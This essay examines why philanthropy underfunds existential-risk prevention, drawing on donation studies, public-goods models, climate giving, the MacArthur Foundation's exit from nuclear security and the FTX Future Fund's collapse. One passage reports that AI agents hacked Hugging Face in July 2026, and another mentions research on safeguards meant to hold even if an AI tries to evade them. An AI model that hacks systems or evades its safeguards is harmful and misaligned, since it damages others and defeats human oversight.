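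Coefficient's $150 million is less than a tenth of what the American biodefence agency and national stockpile received for 2024, and less than 1% of the yearly amount that the Biden administration requested in 2022 and was refused. Donors could therefore pay for a good prototype of a national warning system, but they would have to give more than a hundred times as much to replace the whole programme.

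*Global catastrophic biological risks*, a guide for philanthropists, reports that after COVID-19 many traditional donors grew as tired of the subject of pandemics as politicians did. It quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, as saying that in government there was "COVID fatigue, let alone interest in taking on things that are bigger than COVID".

### Why most donors wait for the disaster

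Donors can be generous once a disaster is on television. In *Media Coverage and Charitable Giving after the 2004 Tsunami* (2008), Philip Brown and Jessica Minty compared relief agencies' daily online donations after the Indian Ocean tsunami with the amount of American news coverage. An extra minute on the nightly television news raised donations to a typical agency by 13.2% of its daily average, and an extra 700-word story in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* raised them by 18.2%.

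The tsunami struck on December 26, when many Americans are making their last tax-deductible gifts of the year, but the result held up when Brown and Minty accounted for this. It is harder to rule out that a rising death toll might have increased both news coverage and donations, without the coverage causing the donations. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), by Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, avoids this problem for government aid. It examines about 5,000 natural disasters and finds that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't make an earthquake less deadly, so the coverage itself must affect relief. Private donors, who mostly learn about distant disasters from the news, probably react similarly.

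Prevention is harder to raise money for because a disaster that hasn't happened, such as a future pandemic, produces no news footage. Donors neglect preparation even for ordinary disasters. *Measuring the State of Disaster Philanthropy*, the Center for Disaster Philanthropy's series on disaster grants, has regularly found that response and relief get the largest share of funding and preparedness gets a small one. Governments also neglect preparedness, but elections can't be the whole explanation, since foundations don't need votes.

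Part of the explanation is that people give in response to feelings about particular victims. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested this in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007). They paid people five one-dollar bills to fill in a survey, then asked them to donate to Save the Children. People who read about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, which was 40% less than people gave after reading about Rokia alone.

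In experiments, people gave more to help Rokia, a girl in Mali, than to help victims described only by statistics. An appeal to prevent extinction has no single victim like her, because its victims are either everyone or people who don't exist yet. The gifts in those experiments were small and made on the spot, while somebody who gives away a hundred million dollars usually has advisers and time to think. But most large donors choose a cause for personal reasons before they bring in advisers.

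In *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* (2013), Ioannis Evangelidis and Bram Van den Bergh compared donations after different natural disasters. People gave more when more people had died, but not when more survivors needed help, although only survivors can use the money. Donors seem to treat deaths as a sign that a disaster is serious, and that sign is missing for a danger that has not yet killed anyone, however many people it could kill.

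There is also the question of whether people regard extinction as especially bad. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity
- a catastrophe that kills everyone

Nearly everybody agrees that 80% of people dying is worse than nobody dying, and that everyone dying is worse still, but people differ on which of these two steps is the greater loss. Someone who mainly counts deaths will say the first, since it kills four times as many people as the second. Someone who thinks about all the future generations will say the second, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing all of them. Only about 23% of participants in the basic version of the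 study chose the second step.

The answers changed a lot when the question changed. About half of respondents thought extinction uniquely bad when asked to consider the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters did when also told that the survivors' descendants would live in a very good future. More people also thought extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when humanity died out because everyone had become sterile and nobody was killed. This suggests that people do value the future but overlook it when they think about billions of violent deaths.

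This study measured opinions rather than donations, but it may still explain a good deal about who gives. Participants did think that humanity should prevent extinction. But a donor who thinks of extinction as a very large disaster will compare it with malaria or famine, which are killing people now, and may reasonably fund those instead. The minority who think mainly of future generations will put extinction far ahead of everything else. A short argument can move people from one group to the other, at least while they complete a survey.

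A vivid warning about AI came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some giving rose soon afterwards. In September the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million of grants from its main round, when it had expected $14 million to $28 million. But $29 million of that came from Moskovitz, who had been funding AI safety for about a decade, and without him the round would have been only a little above the forecast. Coefficient says it expanded its own giving because advanced AI may arrive sooner than it had thought and new donors may soon enter the field. We can't determine from the timing alone how much the hack contributed.

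### Small donors

Ordinary people can give to this work, but few do. Longview Philanthropy runs the Emerging Challenges Fund, which accepts gifts of any size to reduce catastrophic risks from new technology. In 2025 it received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, or about $690 each. This was 0.3% of the AI safety total for the year. It would take about 2.7 million donors giving $690 each to match what the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

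Small donors are also losing the funds that served them. According to Manifund, Longview is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund and asks for more than $100,000 from donors to its private funds. The Long-Term Future Fund used to grant $5 million to $6 million a year, but it recorded only $1.2 million of grants in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its successor began with about $1 million. The managers who left cited institutional friction as one reason, so the closure may have little to do with how much the public wanted to give.

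People who have sold a company form a middle group between small donors and billionaires. Founders Pledge, a charity whose members promise to give away part of the proceeds when they sell their businesses, received $10.8 million for its catastrophic risks programme in 2025 (Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*). The programme works mainly on defusing tension between the United States, Russia and China. Giving to it had grown by 277% in a year, which implies about $2.9 million in 2024. The 2025 total is still only about what Coefficient gives to AI safety in four days at its 2026 rate.

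### How long donors took to respond to climate change

Climate change shows how philanthropy responds to a global risk after governments have recognised it. The United Nations helped to set up a scientific panel on climate change in 1988, and more than 150 countries signed a treaty in 1992. Yet 27 years later, in 2019, foundations were giving only $1.7 billion a year to limit climate change. Their giving then rose quickly, to $4.8 billion in 2023, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2024). *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) reports $6 billion for 2024, apparently also for foundations alone. That is growth of about 29% a year since 2019.

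Including gifts from individuals, climate's share of world giving passed 2% for the first time in 2024, 32 years after the UN climate treaty. By then donors could see heatwaves and wildfires for themselves, and a few very rich people had started giving to the field (Jeff Bezos alone pledged $10 billion in 2020). We can't tell from the totals whether science, visible damage or new fortunes did most to bring the money in. Charities working on a danger that gives no visible warning might have to raise money without any damage to point to.

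If AI safety funding grew 29% a year from its expected 2026 total, it would reach 2% of world giving, about $14 billion, in roughly eight years. Most of that money would come too late if AI transforms the world within the next few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks it could, though eight years might be fine for a danger that unfolds over a century. Coefficient Giving's staff also point out that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years.

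Climate giving is also geographically concentrated, with the United States and Europe receiving more than 70% of the foundation money that goes to a single country or region. The imbalance grew in 2024. Menon's explanations include a shortage of organisations ready to receive grants and the difficulty of checking applicants in unfamiliar places. Muehlhauser makes a similar complaint about AI. Such an imbalance would be a serious weakness against some dangers, since a pathogen network with excellent coverage of Boston and Berlin could miss an outbreak that began in Kinshasa.

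Donors pay for only a small part of the response to climate change. Investment in clean energy reached $2.2 trillion in 2025, more than a hundred times what philanthropists gave to fight climate change in 2024. Investors put up most of that money because they can sell the electricity. Nobody has found a similar way to sell protection from extinction, so donors who worry about engineered pathogens can't expect investors to follow on the same scale.

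### Donors who did not wait

AI safety is the best evidence against premise 2. Coefficient has made AI grants since 2015, and Manifund's database of AI safety funding lists grants from as early as 2007. These donors had no disaster to react to, and for most of that time AI systems could do little that was dangerous. The British government founded its AI safety institute only in November 2023.

Early grants from private donors paid for work that governments later used. Coefficient Giving funded a Stanford University group that built Cybench, which tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and supported LAB-Bench, which tests their skills in biology. National AI safety institutes adopted tests of this kind. Coefficient also backed Redwood Research, which designs safeguards that should keep working even if an AI system tries to get around them, and Britain's institute now does similar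 research. Coefficient chose these examples to attract other donors, so they are probably among its best results. Even so, governments would have been further behind if they had needed to start from nothing in 2023.

The donors started early but gave little for years. Coefficient committed only $168 million to its main AI safety work in 2024, nine years after it started. It has admitted that it was slow to see that better AI systems had made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was catching up in 2025. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, started in 2023 by a former investment manager, was already funding some of that research. This is a good argument for having several independent donors, since one may notice what another has missed.

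The field has also attracted surprisingly few new donors. The July 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, were long-standing, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. There have been some additions since. In September, Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years, though his foundation had been making grants in the field since 2023.

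Premise 2 holds for most philanthropists, but a few very rich ones were convinced by an argument about the future before there was much visible evidence. In 2025, four organisations that already existed in 2019 (Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund) supplied 94% of the money in the table. Some of Longview's clients may have joined after 2019, but until 2026 private money for AI safety came mostly from people who had decided to give before ChatGPT existed.

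## Why private donors also leave public goods to others

A donor who understands a danger may still leave the cost of preventing it to somebody else. Countries do this when each would gain from a pathogen network but waits for others to pay, and the same reasoning applies to people. *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (Prajapati, 2025) illustrates this with two roommates who each have ten hours a week to divide between reading and cleaning their room. If each decides alone, each cleans for two hours. Both would be happier if they each cleaned for three hours and twenty minutes, but neither does the extra work because whoever does it gives up reading time while both enjoy the cleaner room.

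### How much people give when each decides alone

The standard economic model of voluntary giving comes from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*. Each person divides their wealth between their own use and a gift to a public good, and takes everyone else's gifts as given. A simple version measures a person's satisfaction as

(1 − a) ln x + a ln G

where x is what the person keeps and G is everybody's gifts added together. The number a, between 0 and 1, is how much the person cares about the public good. The logarithm (ln) means that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have. With nobody else around, a person would give the fraction a of their wealth.

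Suppose ten people have $100 each, and a is 0.1 for all of them. We can work out what they give in three steps:

1. People give until their last dollar is worth as much to them given away as kept. A kept dollar is worth (1 − a)/x and a given dollar is worth a/G, so x = 9G.
2. Each person gives a tenth of the total and keeps the rest, so x = 100 − G/10.
3. Together these give G = 100/9.1, or about $11.

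If the ten people decided together, they would each give $10, for an efficient total of $100. All of them would prefer this to deciding separately, by about as much as they would value becoming 15% richer. But nobody gives $10 alone, because that would add only $10 to the fund instead of $100.

In general, n equal donors give 1/(n(1 − a) + a) of the efficient amount, so the shortfall gets worse as the group grows:

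| Equal donors | Total they give | Efficient total | Share of the efficient total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10 | 100% |
| 10 | $10.99 | $100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | $11.11 | $10,000 | 0.1% |

Going from ten donors to a thousand adds twelve cents.

Suppose a woman with $1,000 joins the original ten. She would give $100 if she were alone. Once the fund holds $100, giving is worthwhile only for people with more than $900, so the other ten stop giving. The fund is nine times as large as before, but it depends entirely on her and is half of the efficient $200. The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it even if she pays the full cost.

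A second rich donor adds little to the total. If a man with $950 joins, he gives about $26, but the woman cuts her gift from $100 to about $76, so the total rises by less than $3.

The model therefore predicts that a large population will depend on its very richest members. As a result, people who give nothing can even gain by handing money to the person who gives, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) describe in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the research that followed the 1986 paper. Suppose the woman lives among 1,000 people with $100 each, and each of them hands her $1. She now has $2,000, so she gives $200 instead of $100 and spends the other $900 she was handed on herself. The others still gain, because doubling the fund is worth more than $1 to each of them. A tax of $1 each, spent directly on the public good, would have put the whole $1,000 into the fund.

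### What the model leaves out

The model is plainly wrong as a description of charity in general. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that it predicts the fraction of people who give will shrink towards zero as the economy grows. But most American households give every year, and average giving is nearly 2% of income, according to *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013). The model also implies that donors with the same tastes all have the same amount left to spend on themselves. In the example above, the two rich donors each keep about $924. In reality, billionaires who give to charity have far more left to spend on themselves than people who give $50.

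One thing missing from this model is that people enjoy giving. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, calls this a "warm glow" and lists social pressure, guilt and sympathy as other possible motives. Even a small warm glow raises donations a lot. Suppose people put a weight of 0.02 on the size of their own gift, 0.1 on the total and 0.88 on what they keep. A thousand people with $100 each then give about $2,230 in total, compared with $11 without the warm glow. This is much closer to how people give in practice, but still less than a fifth of the efficient amount.

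Warm glow, the satisfaction people get from giving, may not lead to much funding for protection against existential risk. People can get it from any charity, and they seem to get more of it from helping one hungry girl than from helping millions of strangers. Donors who give for this feeling also have little reason to check whether their gift is needed, so they are less likely to stop giving when a government starts funding the same work, but also less likely to step in when government funding ends.

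Moral conviction can also overcome free riding. *Reciprocity* (Sugden, 1984) describes people who feel obliged to contribute to a public good if the others in their group do. A norm like this could keep a village lifeboat running for generations. It is less useful for a new cause, because people who see nobody else giving have no obligation to give. Other people give a fixed share of their income whatever anyone else does, as some religions require. They do not give less in total when a rich donor arrives, but they may decide that her cause no longer needs them and give to another.

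Donors who count future people as well as those alive today have a much larger a. If the woman with $1,000 has an a of 0.5 instead of 0.1, she gives $500. People with an a of 0.1 then give nothing unless they have more than $4,500. So a convinced donor can support a cause while much richer people give nothing, partly because she has already given. This may partly explain why one couple supplies so much of the money for AI safety.

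Even convinced donors can free ride on each other. Two people who each have $1,000 and put equal weight on the public good and their other spending (a = 0.5) would each give $333, although both would prefer that each gave $500. But a billionaire philanthropist who doesn't fund a virus detector probably spends the money on another charity rather than on themselves, so the incentive to free ride depends on how each donor values what the other would otherwise fund. If both think malaria nets are the next best cause, it makes no difference which of them buys the nets and which buys the detector, so neither has a reason to hold back. If one would otherwise fund nets and the other an opera house, each would like the other to pay for the detector.

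### When one donor is enough

The model also assumes that gifts add up, so that ten small gifts are as good as one gift ten times the size. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods do not work this way. If several laboratories develop a vaccine against the same virus, everyone will want the best one, so only the largest contribution counts. In other cases only the smallest counts. Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each citizen builds the sea wall on his own land, and the sea floods in over the lowest stretch however high the others are.

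| What safety depends on | A technological example | Can one donor be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Engineers search the software of power grids for flaws that an attacker could use. Each flaw they fix makes the grids a little safer. | Yes, if she can pay for most of the work. |
| The best single effort | Laboratories race to design a vaccine against an engineered virus, and the world uses the best one. | Yes. |
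| The weakest effort | Companies that sell DNA check their orders for dangerous genes, and a terrorist looks for the one that does not. | No, unless she can get every company to check. |

If there are ten DNA companies and a donor pays for perfect checks at nine of them, a determined terrorist will order from the tenth. The checks still give some protection, because a careless terrorist may not find the tenth company, but much less than nine-tenths of what checks at all ten would give.

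Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, argue that free riding should be greatest when only the best effort counts and least when only the weakest does. A second-best vaccine is nearly useless, so everyone except the leader has a reason to do nothing. But a citizen who builds his part of a sea wall too low floods himself as well as his neighbors. They had people play both kinds of game for money, along with a third in which everyone's contributions add up. Players took turns to decide, and the results strongly matched the theory.

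Donors have the most reason to leave a project to each other when any one of them could fund it alone. If five billionaires could each pay for a vaccine, each may wait a year to see whether another will.

The weakest-effort result is less encouraging outside the laboratory. A player who spoils a game loses money in proportion to the damage, but a DNA company that skips its checks saves money at once, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Even companies that want to be careful may skip their checks if they expect a competitor to be careless, since the checks would then achieve little.

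Some dangers combine these cases. To keep advanced AI under control, somebody has to invent a method that works, and only the best method matters. But if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, every developer has to use that method. A donor could pay for the invention and still have no way to make the most reckless company adopt it.

### What happens when governments also pay

In the model, government money can replace private gifts without raising the total. Suppose the government takes $1 from each of the ten equal donors and puts the $10 into the fund. Each donor then cuts their gift from $1.10 to 10 cents, and the total stays at $10.99. Crowding out is complete in this case, but it is incomplete if the government also taxes people who were not giving, because they have no gift to cut.

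*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) is the best-known attempt to measure crowding out in real charities. It uses tax returns from more than 8,000 American charities between 1985 and 2002, mostly social services such as shelters and food banks. Simply comparing grants with gifts would be misleading, because an event such as a hurricane increases both and makes it look as though grants attract donors. Andreoni and Payne therefore used statistical methods to isolate changes in grants that such events had not caused.

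They estimated that each extra $1,000 of government grants reduced private donations by $727:

- Donors' direct response to the grant was to give $45 more.
- The charity spent $137 less on fundraising, and this cost it $772 in donations.

The government grant left the charity only $410 better off, including what it saved on fundraising. Donors gave less because the charity stopped asking them, not because they realized the government was now paying, which is the classic theory's explanation. Most of them probably never knew about the grant.

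The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Crowding out Both Sides of the Philanthropy Market* (Andreoni and Payne, 2008), used about 3,100 charities and put crowding out at 56%. Most earlier research by others found very little, and some found that grants bring in donations. The results depend heavily on the method. In a 1998 study, Payne found no crowding out with a simple comparison, but about 50% after correcting for events like hurricanes. The 2011 estimate also leaves out charities that never raise funds or never receive grants.

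These results may not carry over well to existential risk. A homeless shelter has thousands of donors who never see its accounts, while a biosecurity institute may have only two or three, who read its budget before they give and would know at once if it won a government grant. Direct crowding out could be larger than in the study, and crowding out through reduced fundraising could be smaller.

The effect of crowding out also depends on where the donor's money goes next, which a charity's tax return doesn't show. If a government takes over a virus-detection programme and the donor who started it moves her money to an unfunded idea, total protection increases. If she spends it on herself, much of the government's money has only replaced hers. Charities can also crowd out governments, as when a public agency leaves a job to a charity that has promised to do it. NASA came close to this when it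 counted on the B612 Foundation's planned asteroid telescope.

### Getting donors to give together

An outside donor can reduce free riding by attaching conditions to her money. Suppose the ten equal donors together give $10.99 to a public good, and she has another $10.99 to spend on it. If she puts it in the fund with no conditions, they cut their gifts to almost nothing and the total rises by 12 cents, to $11.11. If she instead promises to use it to match their gifts dollar for dollar, they keep giving $10.99 and the total doubles to about $22. According to Faias and colleagues, a small matching grant in theory always benefits everyone if everyone already donates, and sometimes does if some people do not.

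Matching also works to some extent in practice. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports an experiment that sent letters to about 50,000 past donors to an American political charity. An offer to match gifts increased the money raised per letter by 19%. Offering two or three dollars for each dollar given raised no more than offering one. That increase is worthwhile, but ten equal donors in the model would have to give about nine times as much to reach the efficient amount.

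A match is also real only if the matching donor would otherwise have kept the money or spent it elsewhere. If she would have given the full amount anyway, the other donors have added only their own gifts, and the offer has misled them.

Large foundations sometimes use their money to bring in other donors. Andreoni and Payne describe how the Gates Foundation worked with Rotary International, a network of local service clubs, to encourage clubs around the world to raise money for eradicating polio. Polio has visible victims and a clear end point, so it is easier to explain to club members than a safety test for AI models.

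An assurance contract is another way to get donors to give together. People promise money towards a project, and the organiser collects it only if the promises cover the cost. Suppose a telescope costs $100, ten people each value it at $15, and each promises $10. If anyone drops out, there will be no telescope, so each person should stay in and pay $10 for something worth $15 to them rather than get nothing. Without the contract, each would worry about losing $10 if the others did not pay.

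This argument gets weaker as a project needs more backers. If the telescope needs 10,000, the chance that any one promise decides whether it gets funded is tiny, and many people will hope that 10,000 others sign up. The argument also depends on the project having a known price, so it suits a telescope better than AI safety as a whole.

John List and David Lucking-Reiley tested a similar promise in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002), during a university's campaign to buy computers. Promising a refund if the campaign failed raised contributions by about 20%. Seed money had a far larger effect. People gave nearly six times as much when the letters said that the university had already raised 67% of the target instead of 10%. The standard model predicts the opposite, that people will give less to a fuller fund. People may take a large early gift as a sign that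 the project is good, or that it will happen.

If the same is true of existential risk, a famous donor's early gift could attract other money instead of replacing it. But the campaign was small and the computers were an ordinary purchase, so the result is only weak evidence about programmes that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Charities can also ask more people to give. Weisbrod and Dominguez (1983) asked in *Demand for Collective Goods in Private Nonprofit Markets* whether advertising could overcome free riding. In the 2011 crowding-out study, each dollar of fundraising brought in more than five dollars of donations.

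### Do charities fill the gaps that governments leave?

In the 1970s, the economist Burton Weisbrod proposed a more hopeful theory of charities. He started from the idea that elected governments supply about as much of a public good as the median voter wants. Prajapati explains that this follows from majority voting if everyone has one favourite level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it. Weisbrod argued that people who want more than the median voter does set up voluntary organisations to provide it.

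This theory fits existential risk quite well. A minority of people think extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills most of humanity, and some of them have founded or funded organisations to prevent extinction. The theory explains why such organisations exist, but not how much of the gap left by governments they fill.

Suppose ten people have $100 each. Nine care little about a public good (their a is 0.05) and one cares a lot (hers is 0.5). They vote on a tax that takes the same percentage from everyone. The nine want 5% and win, so the government spends $50 on the good. The tenth wanted 50%, which would have raised $500. She has $95 left after tax and gives $22.50 of it. Weisbrod was right that she would give, but her gift closes only a twentieth of the $450 gap between what the government spends and what she wanted it to spend.

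Voting can also do much better than giving. If the original ten equal people, who gave $11 between them, vote on a tax, they will all choose 10%, which raises the efficient amount of $100. People may thus give almost nothing to a cause and still want the government to fund it, because a tax makes everybody else contribute too. Low donations therefore don't show that the public doesn't care about preventing extinction.

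Lester Salamon, an American scholar of the non-profit sector, turned Weisbrod's theory around. In *Of Market Failure, Voluntary Failure, and Third-Party Government* (1987), he argued that voluntary organisations usually respond to a problem before governments do, and that governments step in where charity falls short. He called the shortfalls "voluntary failure" and described four of them:

- **Too little money.** Free riding keeps donations low, and they often fall in a recession, when people need help most.
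- **Uneven coverage.** Donors favour some groups and causes, so others get nothing. In the United States, gifts of more than $1 million go mostly to education and health.
- **Donor control.** The people with the money decide what the problem is. When Coefficient Giving was slow to see the value of technical research on AI safety, most of the field's money was slow with it.
- **Amateurism.** Charities may rely on well-meaning people without the right training.

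The first three apply strongly to existential risk. Amateurism fits the Lifeboat Foundation's plans for space habitats, but it does not describe AI safety today well, since donors there pay for specialists whose methods government institutes have adopted.

Salamon's order of events also fits AI better than Weisbrod's. Coefficient Giving was making grants eight years before the British government set up its AI safety institute, so it was not adding to a public programme that the median voter had chosen. The order for pandemics was closer to Weisbrod's, because governments already had stockpiles and vaccine programmes, and a few donors who thought these inadequate paid for additions such as SecureBio's detection system.

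The theories lead to different advice for a government. If Weisbrod is right, charities show that a minority wants more protection than most voters do, and a government could reasonably leave that minority to pay for it. Salamon's theory suggests instead that a charity's early work may show that everyone needs protection which donors can't afford to provide. He thought governments and charities could make up for each other's weaknesses, because governments can raise money reliably through taxes and charities can start small and adapt quickly. He therefore favoured having governments pay for much of the work and charities carry it out.

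## How long private funding lasts when few donors supply it

Nuclear weapons have been a danger since 1945, so funding for protection against them has to last for generations. Nuclear security philanthropy pays for arms-control research, unofficial talks between rival countries and the training of experts. A handful of foundations have always supplied most of this money, and in 2021 one of the largest decided to leave the field.

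### Why the MacArthur Foundation left

The MacArthur Foundation, a large endowed foundation in Chicago, started its peace and security programme in 1984, mainly because board member Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser, cared about the subject. It then made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants worth about $550 million, or roughly $14 million a year, according to its own account, *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*.

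In 2015 the foundation made this work a "Big Bet", a programme with an ambitious goal and a deadline. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the goal was to end the production of material usable in nuclear weapons and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. The consulting firm ORS Impact reviewed the programme and found no clear "line of sight" from the work to that goal in the time left. In February 2021 the foundation published the review and told its grantees that it would end the programme. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, gave the same reason and called the decision hard.

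The review gave the MacArthur Foundation good reason to drop its goal, but less reason to stop funding the subject. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* quotes Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, who pointed out that people have been trying to end the production of bomb material since the 1960s and thought it unrealistic to expect a breakthrough in five to ten years. Michael Krepon, an arms-control expert whose work the foundation had supported, was angrier. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he argued that problems like this one need managing year after year, and that every year without a nuclear war should count as a success. He also noted that the foundation's assets had grown with the stock market, so it wasn't short of money.

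Staff changes may have mattered as much as the review. The president who created the Big Bets left in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run Ploughshares, a smaller fund that gives only to nuclear work. After they left, the programme, which had begun with one board member's enthusiasm, may have had few defenders.

The foundation's president, John Palfrey, reasonably defended ending programmes in general, arguing that a foundation that never ends any cannot take up new problems or new grantees. Alexandra Toma, who has worked in nuclear philanthropy for more than 15 years, adds that some funders keep a favourite group on "philanthropic life-support", paying it enough to survive but too little to do its job well. Long-lasting funding is therefore not always good, but donors' freedom to move on makes their money hard to rely on.

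### How much of the money was MacArthur's

Private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020, and about a third of this, roughly $15 million a year, came from the MacArthur Foundation, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). Other estimates of its share are 45%, a figure attributed to the foundation itself, and about half.

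Both the foundation's grants and the field's total funding can change. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts the foundation's grants at around $20 million a year since 2015. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists yearly totals from the funders' shared database that fall from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021.

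| MacArthur's yearly grants | Field total | MacArthur's share |
|---|---|---|
| $15M | $83.7M (2018) | 18% |
| $15M | $47M (average, 2014–2020) | 32% |
| $20M | $47M (average, 2014–2020) | 43% |
| $15M | $33.5M (2020) | 45% |
| $15M | $27.2M (2021) | 55% |

These estimates are rough, because they compare an average for the foundation with single-year totals for the field, and foundations often record a three-year grant in the year they approve it. The totals for the most recent years may also have been incomplete when copied. The estimates may cover different recipients too, since some people count only civil society groups, most of them American. A third is the safest figure for the whole period, and a half is plausible for the years just before the foundation's exit.

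The swings are interesting in themselves. The total fell by 60% between 2018 and 2020, before the foundation had announced anything.

### What happened to the grantees

MacArthur withdrew gradually, giving grantees nearly three years' notice and committing $30 million to a final "capstone" programme from 2021 to 2023. About $12.8 million went to ten organisations it considered essential to the field, as flexible funding they could spend on rent and salaries. Most of the rest paid for recruiting new people, research that questioned nuclear deterrence, and work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power.

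The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) summarises an outside evaluation that drew on 62 interviews between December 2022 and July 2024. All ten essential organisations had tried to raise other money. Nearly half had found some, which could mean anything from a small grant to full replacement of MacArthur's funding. Most of the ten worried about whether they could keep working as before, and a couple thought that they or the field were in crisis. A few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Their departure undid part of the foundation's recent work, since $5.5 million of its final funding was meant to bring in new people.

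These results are probably too favourable. The evaluators assessed organisations that received final grants, of which there were 33 in the four main parts of the programme. The foundation had supported 87 organisations since 2014, and those that received no final grant may have done worse. The interviews also ended about seven months after the programme closed, when some grantees may still have had money to spend.

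Groups had very different experiences. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lost its largest grant, worth $335,000 a year, its director, Tierney, told supporters. By 2024 he said the organisation was stable and would adjust. Rachel Bronson, who then led the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the funder's exit disruptive for the field but was grateful for the long notice.

### Who replaced the money

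In 2022 Toma expected the gap to be fairly small. Longview Philanthropy planned to start giving around $10 million a year to nuclear security, which would replace most of MacArthur's $15 million and leave the field with about $42 million a year instead of $47 million. She thought even the old total was far too low and warned that experts might leave the field for good. For comparison, the American government planned to spend about $63 billion a year on its nuclear forces.

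The most visible response came in April 2025, when the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that had funded nuclear work since 1983, announced a group of donors now called the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. The other members were Longview, Founders Pledge, the PAX sapiens foundation and an anonymous donor. They started with $10.2 million to give away over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur used to give. Some of it would probably have gone to nuclear work anyway, because Carnegie and Longview were already funding it.

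The consortium's first round drew requests for far more money than it awarded. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) invited requests for between $50,000 and $750,000, and nearly 500 applications arrived. The corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that twelve succeeded, sharing $5.44 million. Even if every applicant had asked for the minimum, the requests would have totaled almost $25 million. A success rate of 2.4% suggests that donors turned down good projects as well as weak ones.

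Carnegie now describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) covers twenty grants, and a few months earlier the foundation gave $3.2 million to seven other projects (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025)). The $8.2 million includes Carnegie's $2.985 million contribution to the consortium's first round. Counting that contribution only once, Carnegie and the consortium announced about $10.7 million on the same day in January 2026.

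One week later, on February 5, New START expired. It was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and it had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. More philanthropy would probably not have saved it. Toma had written almost four years earlier that the treaty could not be extended again and that no successor was in prospect. But the exit left the experts who might work out what comes next looking for money during the treaty's last years. One of the new grants pays the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study whether anyone could check for nuclear warheads in orbit, and it arrived just as the inspections under New START lost their legal basis.

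The Carnegie Corporation of New York opened a second round in April 2026. Its *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) offers up to $1 million over three years, compared with $750,000 over two years in the first round. Applications closed in May, and decisions are due in late autumn or winter.

### The FTX Future Fund

Grantees of the FTX Future Fund had days rather than years to prepare for losing their funding. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund in February 2022 to reduce existential risks and improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its staff planned to give at least $100 million that year and said the total might reach $1 billion. They reported $132 million of grants and investments by the end of June and about $160 million by September, including money promised but not yet paid.

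Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX in early November 2022, but the company could not repay them because it had secretly lent much of their money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The fund's staff resigned on November 10 and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

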